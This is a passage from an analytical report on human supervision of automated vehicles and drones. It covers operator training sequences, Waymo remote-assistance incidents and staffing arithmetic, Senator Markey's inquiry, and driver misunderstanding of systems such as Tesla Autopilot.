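Records of Predator drone landings support the same conclusion. *Design of a Common UAS Operator Interface* (Alicia, Plumlee and colleagues, 2009) cites figures showing that 67 per cent of the drone's mishaps happened during landing and that human error caused three-quarters of those. In 81 per cent of the human-error cases, the nose wheel touched down first, so this one error accounts for about 40 per cent of all Predator mishaps. The pilots were landing with a fixed forward camera whose picture was delayed by nearly a quarter of a second. When so many pilots make the same mistake, the control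 station is a more likely cause than their training. The two experts consulted for the paper wanted take-off and landing automated as far as possible.

A good interface can also reduce how much operators have to learn. Alicia and colleagues compared the operator's tasks on the Predator and the Global Hawk, a larger surveillance drone, and found that all 28 emergency tasks were the same on both. With a common control station, an operator who changed aircraft would not have to relearn them.

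There is a strong case against spending the whole training budget on design, because automating a job removes the need for one skill and usually creates the need for another. The Watchkeeper landed itself, so its pilots didn't need to judge the height of the wheels, but they did need to recognise a failed automatic landing, which is rarer and harder to practise. Van Paassen and his co-authors (2024) argue that operators will still need simulator training with automation and equipment failures even when advanced AI supports their work. Bainbridge made much the same point about industrial plants four decades ago.

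Some failures will surprise both the designer and the operator. Someone then has to work out what is happening from what the station shows, and no display or interlock can remove that task. Training time is too valuable to spend teaching people how a badly designed lever works when an engineer could fix the lever.

### A training sequence

The sequence below assumes that engineers have already removed the traps they know about. Its steps rest on very different kinds of evidence.

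| Step | What the trainee does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Work by hand | Controls a simulated robot and diagnoses faults without help until they pass a test | Practice; Reichenbach and colleagues required this of participants but did not test its effect |
| 2. Learn the job | Learns what the operator must watch and decide, then the main limitations | Experiment, with car drivers |
| 3. Use working automation | Completes normal missions and learns the real failure rate | Weak experimental evidence, from Freedy and colleagues |
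| 4. Meet failures | Faces missed alarms and wrong advice without notice, with feedback afterwards | Experiment, with students |
| 5. Meet varied failures | Handles failures that differ in speed and severity, and two at once | Inference from experiments; accident reports |
| 6. Take over cold | Joins an unfamiliar situation and has to act within a realistic time | Theory and accident reports |
| 7. Work under supervision | Operates real robots with an experienced person in the room | Practice |
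| 8. Come back for drills | Repeats steps 4 to 6 with new failures | Practice; no tested interval |

The fourth step has the best support and takes little time. Bahner's trainees encountered their two failures during an hour of practice. The feedback is essential, because the session will only further reassure a trainee who never discovers that the alarm missed something.

Operator drills can use the method proposed in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), which is to plant errors in an AI system's output and see whether users catch them. Missing an obvious error is a stronger sign of over-reliance than missing a subtle one. If a planted error could quickly become dangerous, the proposal confines drills to a dedicated training environment, which rules out showing a false reading to an operator who is flying a real drone.

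Organisations also have to enforce a pass mark when they are short of operators. The Nogales pilot was flying before he had finished his training. An operator who fails a drill should go back to supervised work until they pass, even if that leaves some robots unused.

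## Records of robotaxi fleets and their remote staff

Robotaxi companies log what their remote assistants do on every shift, in real traffic. This evidence differs from that of training experiments, where people know they are taking part in a study, but the companies publish very little of it. Most of the public evidence comes from two incidents, the companies' own descriptions, and an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026.

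### From request to answer

When a Waymo car's software encounters something ambiguous, such as traffic cones in an unusual pattern, it sends a request for help. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the remote assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras, which can be rewound, and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car has detected around it. The assistant usually answers a question, such as which lane the cones close off, but can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The car keeps control of the driving throughout, and its software determines whether to follow the advice.

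Aurora's driverless trucks send requests in much the same way. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, adds that a truck should stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Markey's office published this reply with those of the other six companies, whose requests take different forms. According to Motional's reply, its car stops and sends its plan to the assistant, who approves or replaces it. May Mobility's assistants also approve or suggest manoeuvres, and Zoox's screen shows what the car intends to do.

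Approving a plan is much like the task in the transparency experiments, where students often accepted wrong recommendations. A factual question doesn't steer the assistant towards a plan, but it can hide the consequences of the answer. Unlike someone who approves "pass the bus", someone who answers a question about the bus may not know what they are allowing unless the screen shows what the car will do next.

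In its reply to Markey, Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an assistant answers. When an assistant does answer, the exchange takes seconds, and the assistant returns to a shared pool to wait for another car's request. Assistants are therefore likely to face an unfamiliar scene with each request, without the preparation time that Bainbridge thought operators needed.

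A car also has to detect its own difficulty before it can request help, so remote staff receive no request when its software makes an error with high confidence. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a shooting exposed the limits of remote supervision when a vehicle or the public needs urgent intervention. Tesla also lets passengers call for help, but this doesn't help a police officer when the car is empty.

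### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after a remote assistant in Michigan answered "No" to the car's prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB's reconstruction from video, the Waymo car approached from the opposite direction in clear daylight and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, whose red lights were flashing. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. A fourth passed after the Waymo car had sent its prompt and before the assistant answered. When the Waymo car drove on, the car behind it followed.

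In this preliminary account, dated 3 March 2026, the NTSB does not report what the assistant saw, how long they took, or which answers the screen offered, and it had not yet determined a probable cause. Judging by the wording of the prompt, a careful person could make a mistake in several ways.

The prompt joins two facts, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. "No" is therefore the right answer to two quite different scenes, and some scenes have no right answer at all:

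| What the assistant sees | Answer that fits |
|---|---|
| A school bus with its signals on | Yes |
| A school bus with its signals off | No |
| Some other vehicle | No |
| A school bus whose signals are hard to make out | Neither |
| Flashing lights on a vehicle that is hard to make out | Neither |

The NTSB mentions no "cannot tell" option. If there was none, an assistant who could see the bus but not its lights might have chosen "No", meaning that they saw no signals. Four cars had driven past the bus as if its lights were off, which may have encouraged this answer. The assistant may also have pressed the wrong button.

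A wrong "No" sends the car past children who may be crossing, whereas a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait needlessly. Yet a single person's "No" was enough to release the car. A safer prompt would ask about the bus and the signals separately, offer "cannot tell" as an answer, and keep the car stopped if the operator chose it. It would also show what the car will do after each answer.

The company could also require a second assistant to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. Suppose each assistant wrongly answers "No" in 1 case out of 200. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 1 case out of 40,000. But if half of the errors came from poor pictures that mislead everyone, both would be wrong in about 1 case out of 400. A different camera angle or a few more seconds of video might then help more than a second person, and would not add a confirmation that people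 learn to click through.

Waymo's cars have also passed school buses because of their software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, traces one fault to an August 2025 software release. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' actions, so it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault and finished installing a correction on 17 November, eight weeks before the incident in which the assistant answered "No".

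That correction could not prevent a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the update. Austin's schools had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. These counts do not separate software errors from wrong answers by remote assistants, although the two need different remedies.

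In its defence, Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because schools close for the summer and a car receives a citation only if someone records the violation.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but at some they sent an assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The outage caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

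SFCTA, the local transportation authority, describes the effects more fully in its summary of a city hearing held the following March. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and the company eventually suspended its service. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's emergency crews moved at least two. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Because of the surge, Waymo also took longer to answer the telephone line that emergency crews use to report a problem car.

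Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. A single request takes an assistant a few seconds, so the precaution must have seemed to add little work. It became a burden when one event prompted so many cars to send requests at the same time. Many of the cars blocked other traffic while they waited for an answer, so waiting was not a safe default either.

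Before Waymo had explained the jams, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the blackout might have cut the cars' wireless links, that the cars might have refused everything the remote assistants proposed, or that the company was bad at sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's later account supports a shortage of capacity, though bad sorting could have made it worse. Smith had noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If ten cars are stuck in a line, answering the last one's request frees none of them, so a queue that handles requests strictly in order of arrival can waste much of the assistants' effort. He suggested that assistants may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

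Smith also questions whether such cars are as autonomous as their classification implies. At level 4 of the industry's scale, a car must be able to reach a safe state without human help. He argues that a car may belong at level 3 if it stops in a live traffic lane to wait for an assistant where a human driver would not stop.

Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had changed its driving software, given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for ranking problems by urgency. Fewer confirmation requests should prevent a repeat of the backlog, but more cars will then cross dark junctions without an assistant checking the decision. Whether that is safer depends on how often the assistants had caught an error, which Waymo has not published. At the hearing, it declined to disclose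 how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many cars it runs per assistant, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

The problem extends beyond San Francisco. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to stop driverless cars from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances.

### How many cars one assistant can serve

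Researchers estimate fan-out, the number of robots one operator can supervise, from two averages. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, define neglect time as how long a robot performs acceptably without help. Interaction time is how long an operator needs to restore or maintain its performance. The usual formula is

fan-out = 1 + (neglect time ÷ interaction time)

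If a robot runs for two minutes unaided and then needs one minute of help, one operator can serve three robots. The operator helps each robot in turn while the other two run, and the first needs help again when the operator finishes with the third.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the company's fleet at 3,000 cars, with about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, or 43 cars for each assistant. Waymo does not say how often the cars need an answer. The table uses invented request rates and assumes that every answer takes 30 seconds:

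| Time a car runs unaided | Fan-out | Cars that 70 assistants can serve | Assistants needed for 3,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 61 | 4,270 | 50 |
| 21 minutes | 43 | 3,010 | 70 |
| 5 minutes | 11 | 770 | 273 |

Seventy assistants can give 140 answers a minute. That is more than enough if each car sends a request every 30 minutes, but far too few if each sends one every five minutes, as might happen in a blackout. At the higher rate, if cars stand still until they get an answer, the fleet settles at about 700 cars driving, 70 getting help and 2,230 waiting. Each car waits about 16 minutes for every answer.

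A local emergency could overload the whole system. If only 1,000 cars needed an answer every five minutes and the other 2,000 still needed one every half hour, the company would need about 124 assistants. Cars in unaffected cities would also have to wait, unless the company reserved some assistants for them.

Longer answers have the same effect as more frequent requests. At one request every 30 minutes, the 70 assistants are fully occupied once the average answer takes 43 seconds instead of 30. The safer school-bus prompt would use some of those 13 seconds because it asks separate questions and gives assistants more time to look. Few requests concern school buses, so assistants would have time for this, but they could not take the same care with every request. Waymo stated in its reply that it measures its assistants' performance by both correctness and handling time, so they may feel pressure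 to hurry even when the queue is short.

Claims Journal links to an October report that Waymo plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars. At 30 seconds per answer, 70 assistants could then help each car only about once every two hours and 20 minutes. In its reply to Markey, Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen substantially as the software has improved, and that staffing will change accordingly. Better software lowers the ordinary demand for help, but a surge depends more on how many cars meet the same problem at once.

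The formula also leaves out the irregular timing of requests. If each assistant had 43 cars of their own and requests came at random, on average one per car every 30 minutes, about two requests in three would arrive while the assistant was busy, and the average wait would be nearly a minute. If all 70 assistants shared the same queue, as Waymo's broadly do, fewer than one request in 100 would have to wait. Sharing works well as long as the cars get into difficulty independently of each other, which is not the case in a blackout.

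Crandall and colleagues consider the two averages too crude for other reasons. Operators need time to decide which robot to help and to understand its situation, and they may choose badly while another robot's performance gets worse. Their model uses records of operators' actions to estimate how a robot's state changes with and without help, how long operators take to switch, and which robot they pick. It then uses these estimates to simulate the whole team. They tested it with people controlling simulated vehicles in a search-and-rescue mission, and report that it described the observed systems accurately. Waymo assigns requests automatically, so its assistants don't choose between cars, but they still have to make sense of each new scene. The model also treats robots as independent, so it would need changes to represent a line of robotaxis blocking each other.

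Waymo's published numbers add further uncertainty because the 3,000 cars are not all on the road at the same time and some of the 70 assistants deal with collisions and the police. Each assistant can also answer only the kinds of request they are certified for. Fan-out is based on time and does not account for whether answers are right, so an assistant who gave instant but wrong answers would still score very well.

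Whether an assistant answers correctly depends partly on where they look. Research reviewed by Zhou and colleagues finds that four things predict where people look: how much an object stands out, how likely they think it is that something will happen there, how much they gain by looking, and how much effort it takes. A flashing light that is tiny in one of several camera pictures stands out very little. If most stopped buses an assistant sees have their signals off, they will also not expect to find them on. A prompt that enlarged the relevant part of the picture would make the light more visible and easier to find.

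Zhou and colleagues had people watch two household robots through six video feeds and then explain why their gaze had moved. Gaze patterns differed between people as well as between scenes, which suggests that no single layout will suit every operator. However, this task is very different from responding to a robotaxi, and the participants' explanations may be wrong.

### Senator Markey's inquiry

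In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their vehicles needed help, who gave it and how long the signals took. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* presents the results, and the companies' replies give more detail.

| Company | Where the remote staff work | One-way signal delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
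| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to the car |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst |

Markey's office takes the spread as a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The companies reply that delay matters much less for advice, because the car handles anything urgent itself. They seem to be right. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, but nearly 70 metres while an assistant spends five seconds studying the scene. The risk of an outdated answer therefore comes mostly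 from the time people need to think, and many of the cars have stopped or slowed down before they request help.

Delay matters more for Tesla, the only one of the seven whose staff can drive a car remotely. In its reply, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. An assistant can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car covers about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, which is enough to hit a pedestrian standing next to it. Tesla says its software checks connection quality before accepting a command, but it gave no delay figures. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets an assistant prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo says it has never used this tool outside training.

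Waymo is also the only one of the seven with staff abroad. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office considers this a safety risk because road rules differ between countries, and it also warns of slower connections and foreign data laws. Waymo replies that it trains these assistants in local road rules, tests their English, retrains them every six months and leaves the most complex emergencies to staff in the United States. The concern is reasonable, because an assistant who didn't know the American rules on school buses might well give a wrong answer. But the assistant who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan. Markey's office asks whether that assistant had a US licence and whether a slow connection delayed the picture. Both problems are possible, but a badly worded prompt could mislead even a licensed driver with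 a fast connection.

The companies respond differently when a remote assistant makes an error. Waymo immediately suspends the assistant's certification until they complete remedial training. May Mobility turns the event into a simulator exercise, counsels the assistant and dismisses those who keep making errors. Aurora says it investigates how the error happened and may change its tools or procedures as a result. If the prompt contributed to the error, other assistants who see it remain at risk of making the same error until the company changes the prompt.

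### Whether a car can reject bad advice

Every company told Markey that its software would not follow unsafe advice. Waymo supports this with a video of a car that waits before taking an assistant's suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. Markey's office replies that the Austin car followed a wrong answer and drove past a school bus, which casts doubt on the assurance.

The two examples involve different kinds of advice. A car can compare a proposed path with what its sensors detect, and reject it if something is in the way. In Austin the assistant instead answered a question, and the answer removed the car's reason for waiting. The lane ahead may well have been clear, in which case a check for obstacles would have found nothing. A car sends a question of fact because its software is uncertain about that fact, so it is poorly placed to check the answer, even if it is designed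 to reject unsafe path suggestions, as Waymo says in its reply.

It could still give some weight to its own evidence. Suppose that the software puts the chance of active signals at 80 per cent, and that assistants are right 99 per cent of the time. If the assistant answers "No", the chance that the signals are on is still

(0.8 × 0.01) ÷ (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 4 per cent

A car that drove on after every such answer would pass an active school bus about once in 26 times. The car could instead wait and ask for another look until the chance fell below a much lower limit. This takes time and would lengthen the queue during a blackout, so the limit should depend on what the car might hit.

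### What the missing numbers would show

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles ask for help. Waymo argues that the number means little, because most requests resolve themselves, and that competitors could learn from it. May Mobility says the figures could mislead because companies count differently. Motional disclosed only that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90 per cent in 2022 to about 6 per cent. This suggests its software has improved at handling these obstacles, but the total number of interactions could have gone up or down.

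Estimating how often a wrong answer leads to a wrong move takes four numbers:

wrong moves = trips × answers per trip × share of answers that are wrong × share of those that the car follows

For Waymo, only the number of trips is public, at more than 400,000 a week. Its remote assistants would give about 40 wrong answers a week if they answered once per trip and were wrong once in 10,000 answers, or if they answered once every ten trips and were wrong once in 1,000. In the first case, Waymo would need to make its cars less dependent on help, and in the second it would need better prompts or training, but an outsider could not tell which case was closer to the truth.

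Waymo's published figures, including those on staffing, are consistent with anything from almost no remote help to several answers on every trip. Seventy assistants working without a break, at 30 seconds per answer, could give 8,400 answers an hour. Waymo's cars complete about 2,400 trips an hour, so the assistants could give at most about 3.5 answers per trip.

TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed an industry guideline, but Waymo's description of the audit includes no error rate. Motional says that its remote staff have never contributed to a crash or near-miss. Waymo, May Mobility and Aurora did not give Markey a list of such events, and Waymo and May Mobility described the information as confidential.

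Regulators may know more than the public does. In a separate inquiry about school zones, NHTSA asked Waymo for the time of each request for remote help, the remote assistant's location and the signal delay, but the public copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers. Markey has since called on NHTSA to investigate the use of remote staff.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that a robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination. Crash rates measure the combination, and Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles. But that figure omits cases such as a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone or an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late. Companies could publish how many wrong answers their remote assistants gave to each type of request, and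 how many of those the cars followed, without revealing how their software works. At least one company, Vay, has published its remote drivers' errors, in a classification of 183 interventions.

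## Surveys and crash data on what users expect automation to do

Robotaxi companies choose, certify and retrain their remote assistants, but carmakers sell driver assistance to anyone with a licence, and buyers start supervising it on the drive home. The system steers within a lane and keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over without warning. SAE classes such systems as Level 2, two levels below a robotaxi.

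Buyers learn about a car's automation from the system's name, the advertising, the manual and the dealer. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) describes interviews with salespeople for six car brands around Boston, many of whom gave inadequate or inaccurate information about safety-critical features.

### What a name suggests

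*What's In A Name?*, a 2018 survey by the American motoring organisation AAA, found that 40 per cent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. That figure covers the names as a group.

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body, that compared five system names using a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers. Interviewers asked each driver about two of the names, chosen at random, and whether various activities would be safe while the system was on. They did not mention the make of car or explain what the system did.

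According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48 per cent of people asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist, the figure was 33 per cent or less. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the others. About 800 people answered for each system name, so the gap in the hands-off answers is far too large to be chance, but only about 50 people thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot.

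Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, yet at most a third of respondents thought this would be safe. Respondents evidently knew little about the systems beyond their names. "Autopilot" had also been in the news for years, so some may have been reacting to Tesla's publicity as well as the name. Few had ever driven a car with such a system, so the survey is better evidence of what newcomers assume than of how owners behave.

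### One car under two names

Singer and Jenness tested whether the way a driving system is described affects how people drive. They recruited 90 people who had never used a Level 2 system and put them in the same Cadillac, with its logos covered and its Super Cruise system renamed. Half learned about the system as "AutonoDrive", in training that emphasised what it could do and how much work it saved. The other half learned about it as "DriveAssist", in training that emphasised its limitations and the driver's responsibility. The training was a printed guide, a video or a ride with a researcher who demonstrated the system.

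Both versions gave the same safety information and neither contained anything false, but they differed in emphasis. In the AutonoDrive video, the driver smiled with her hands behind her head, and the narrator read the limitations quickly in a flat voice.

Nearly everyone in both groups understood that they had to pay continuous attention, but the AutonoDrive group tended to be more confident in the system and more willing to do distracting or risky things while using it. Apparently, people can learn that they must pay attention and still expect the car to drive safely if they don't.

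All participants then drove about 31 miles on a quiet freeway. Singer and Jenness had predicted that the drive would shrink the differences between the groups. Many differences persisted, and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), which published the study, notes that some grew. In some cases people became more confident that the system could handle situations beyond its abilities, after an uneventful half-hour that gave them no reason to doubt it.

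During the drive, the car handed back control without warning. Some drivers took five seconds or more to respond. At the road's 60 mph limit, a car travels more than 130 metres in five seconds. Drivers whose training was a ride-along demonstration were the least likely to respond promptly, and they had kept their hands and feet away from the controls the most. They also found their training more useful than the other groups did. A demonstration in which everything works resembles the training of the warned students in Bahner's study, who practised with an aid that never failed.

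The name and the training changed together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the name. A researcher was in the car throughout, which probably made people more careful than they would be alone.

### Limits that drivers forget

Other experiments suggest that using a system can correct a wrong first impression of it. In one by Beggiato and Krems, which Singer and Jenness review, 51 people read a description of adaptive cruise control that was accurate, left out its problems, or added problems that did not exist. After three simulator drives over six weeks, the groups' beliefs had become more accurate. The people whose description left out the problems ended up trusting the system least, so overselling may lose a manufacturer some trust.

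In a later study by Beggiato's team, fifteen people drove a real car with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. Their trust and understanding settled after about five drives, or three and a half hours. They tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training but never encountered on the road. If this is typical, drivers are most likely to forget the rarest failures, which are the ones they most need to be ready for.

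A first description of an automated system can have serious effects before experience corrects it. In a German simulator study by Körber's team, some drivers read material that promoted trust in an automated car and others read material that lowered it. The first group looked away from the road more, responded more slowly when they urgently had to take over, and crashed more often. The car was Level 3, which allows drivers to look away until it signals them to take over, so the extra glances were not in themselves misuse.

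A dashboard could remind drivers of a limitation at the moment it applies, but only if they understand the display. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes. A dashboard icon was green when the system had detected a car ahead and grey when it had not. Most people struggled to explain what was happening when the car ahead was still out of range, with or without brief training on the icons. Most of the untrained people also had trouble telling when lane centring was inactive. Training helped many people notice this, but they often could not say why it had stopped. The display was accurate, but drivers had to work out for themselves that a grey icon meant they should be ready to brake or steer.

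### What regular users do

In 2022 IIHS published a survey of about 600 people who routinely used one of three systems. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes how the systems differed:

| System | Hands off for long periods? | If the driver steers | Locks out inattentive drivers? | Users comfortable treating it as self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
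| Super Cruise | Yes | Lane centring pauses, then resumes | Yes | 53% |
| Autopilot | No | Lane centring switches off | Yes | 42% |
| ProPILOT Assist | No | Lane centring stays on | No | 12% |

All three groups said they were more likely to do things like eating or texting with the system on than when driving unassisted. Many Super Cruise and Autopilot users also said they could do these things better and more often. Super Cruise users were the most likely to think that an activity became safe once the system was on.

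Super Cruise users were the most relaxed, although at least one other system had a more misleading name in the earlier survey. For people who use a system every week, what it lets them do may matter more than its name. Advertising may also contribute, since Super Cruise commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song.

The owners also differed before they bought their cars. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Both groups were mostly male. For this reason, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, caution that the results may not generalise. The survey also left out owners who had tried a system, distrusted it and stopped using it. People may underreport texting at the wheel, so the answers are more useful for comparing activities than for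 estimating how common they are.

About 40 per cent of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had at some point switched off and would not restart. Some had mistaken a temporary pause for a lockout, so even regular users could misread their system's state.

Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos show that drivers can get past the attention checks, but not how often they do, and some clips could be staged.

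The NTSB found that overreliance on automation contributed to two fatal crashes in which Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles. In March 2026, while opening a hearing on the crashes, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that drivers using automation were much more likely than others to focus on their phones or the car's screen (Associated Press' *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety* (2026)). Automation may cause this distraction, but drivers may also switch it on because they want to use their phones.

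### Inside 956 Autopilot crashes

The largest public set of crash files comes from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which began in August 2021 after Teslas had hit emergency vehicles and their crews' scenes. The regulator reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, and closed the case on 25 April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts them as follows:

| What happened | Crashes |
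|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver unintentionally switched off the steering | 111 |
| Set aside: too little data, another vehicle at fault, Autopilot not in use, or unrelated | 489 |

Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports 109 frontal crashes in which investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten in 19. In crashes where investigators could establish how the driver responded, 82 per cent of drivers had not braked or had braked less than a second before impact.

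NHTSA concluded that there was "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The timings in the crash data are strong evidence that many drivers were not watching the road, but vehicle logs do not record what drivers believed. The logs would look the same whether a driver thought the car would stop for a lorry or knew it might not but had stopped paying attention out of boredom. Correcting the bored driver's beliefs would do little, because that driver needs something to keep them engaged.

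NHTSA also based its explanation on a comparison with rival systems, calling Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with few limits on the system's use. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its own steering off, which could discourage people from taking part in the driving. The other systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed. NHTSA also said that the name Autopilot "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control", whereas rivals used words like "assist" and "team".

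The 111 crashes with the steering switched off look like mode errors. Pushing the wheel hard enough cancelled the automatic steering but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. In the 55 such cases that investigators examined in detail, the driver appeared not to have intended or noticed the change. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later. Better general knowledge of Autopilot's limits would not have helped much, because the driver was wrong about its state at that moment. Steering that resumes by itself would prevent this error.

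Like the accident reports, these files leave out hazards that drivers noticed in time. They also do not show how many miles people drove with Autopilot on.

### The recall and the second inquiry

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars covered by the investigation. Quartz reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's view but agreed to add controls and alerts. According to wording quoted by Teslarati, a software update made the visual alerts more prominent, made the automated steering simpler to switch on and off, added checks for use away from motorways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that the update had reached nearly 99 per cent of the cars by January 2026.

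NHTSA doubted that the update was enough, and on the day it closed the investigation it opened another, described in its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). It had found 20 crashes of the same three kinds in updated cars. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA could not identify any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update (PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024)).

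Twenty crashes in about four and a half months is fewer than five a month, compared with 18 a month in the year to August 2023, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these kinds. The lower rate does not establish that the update reduced crashes, because reports arrive late, the update took time to spread, and the number of miles driven is unknown. NHTSA does not appear to have published a result of the second inquiry.

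Two newer NHTSA investigations concern Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also needs constant supervision. One, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars and more than 50 reports of traffic violations. The other covers 3.2 million cars and examines whether the system fails to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. NHTSA escalated it in March 2026, according to Claims Journal. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report further deaths and question how much the public can learn from partly redacted federal records.

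### California and the word "Autopilot"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of false advertising. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to a line on Tesla's website saying the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

Tesla replied that the case violated its right to free speech and that the DMV had implicitly approved the names by taking no action after learning of them in 2014 and 2016 (Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023)). Neither argument concerns what the names lead drivers to believe.

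An administrative judge held a five-day hearing in July 2025, found the names misleading, and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV adopted the findings in December but, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing and kept both licences, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

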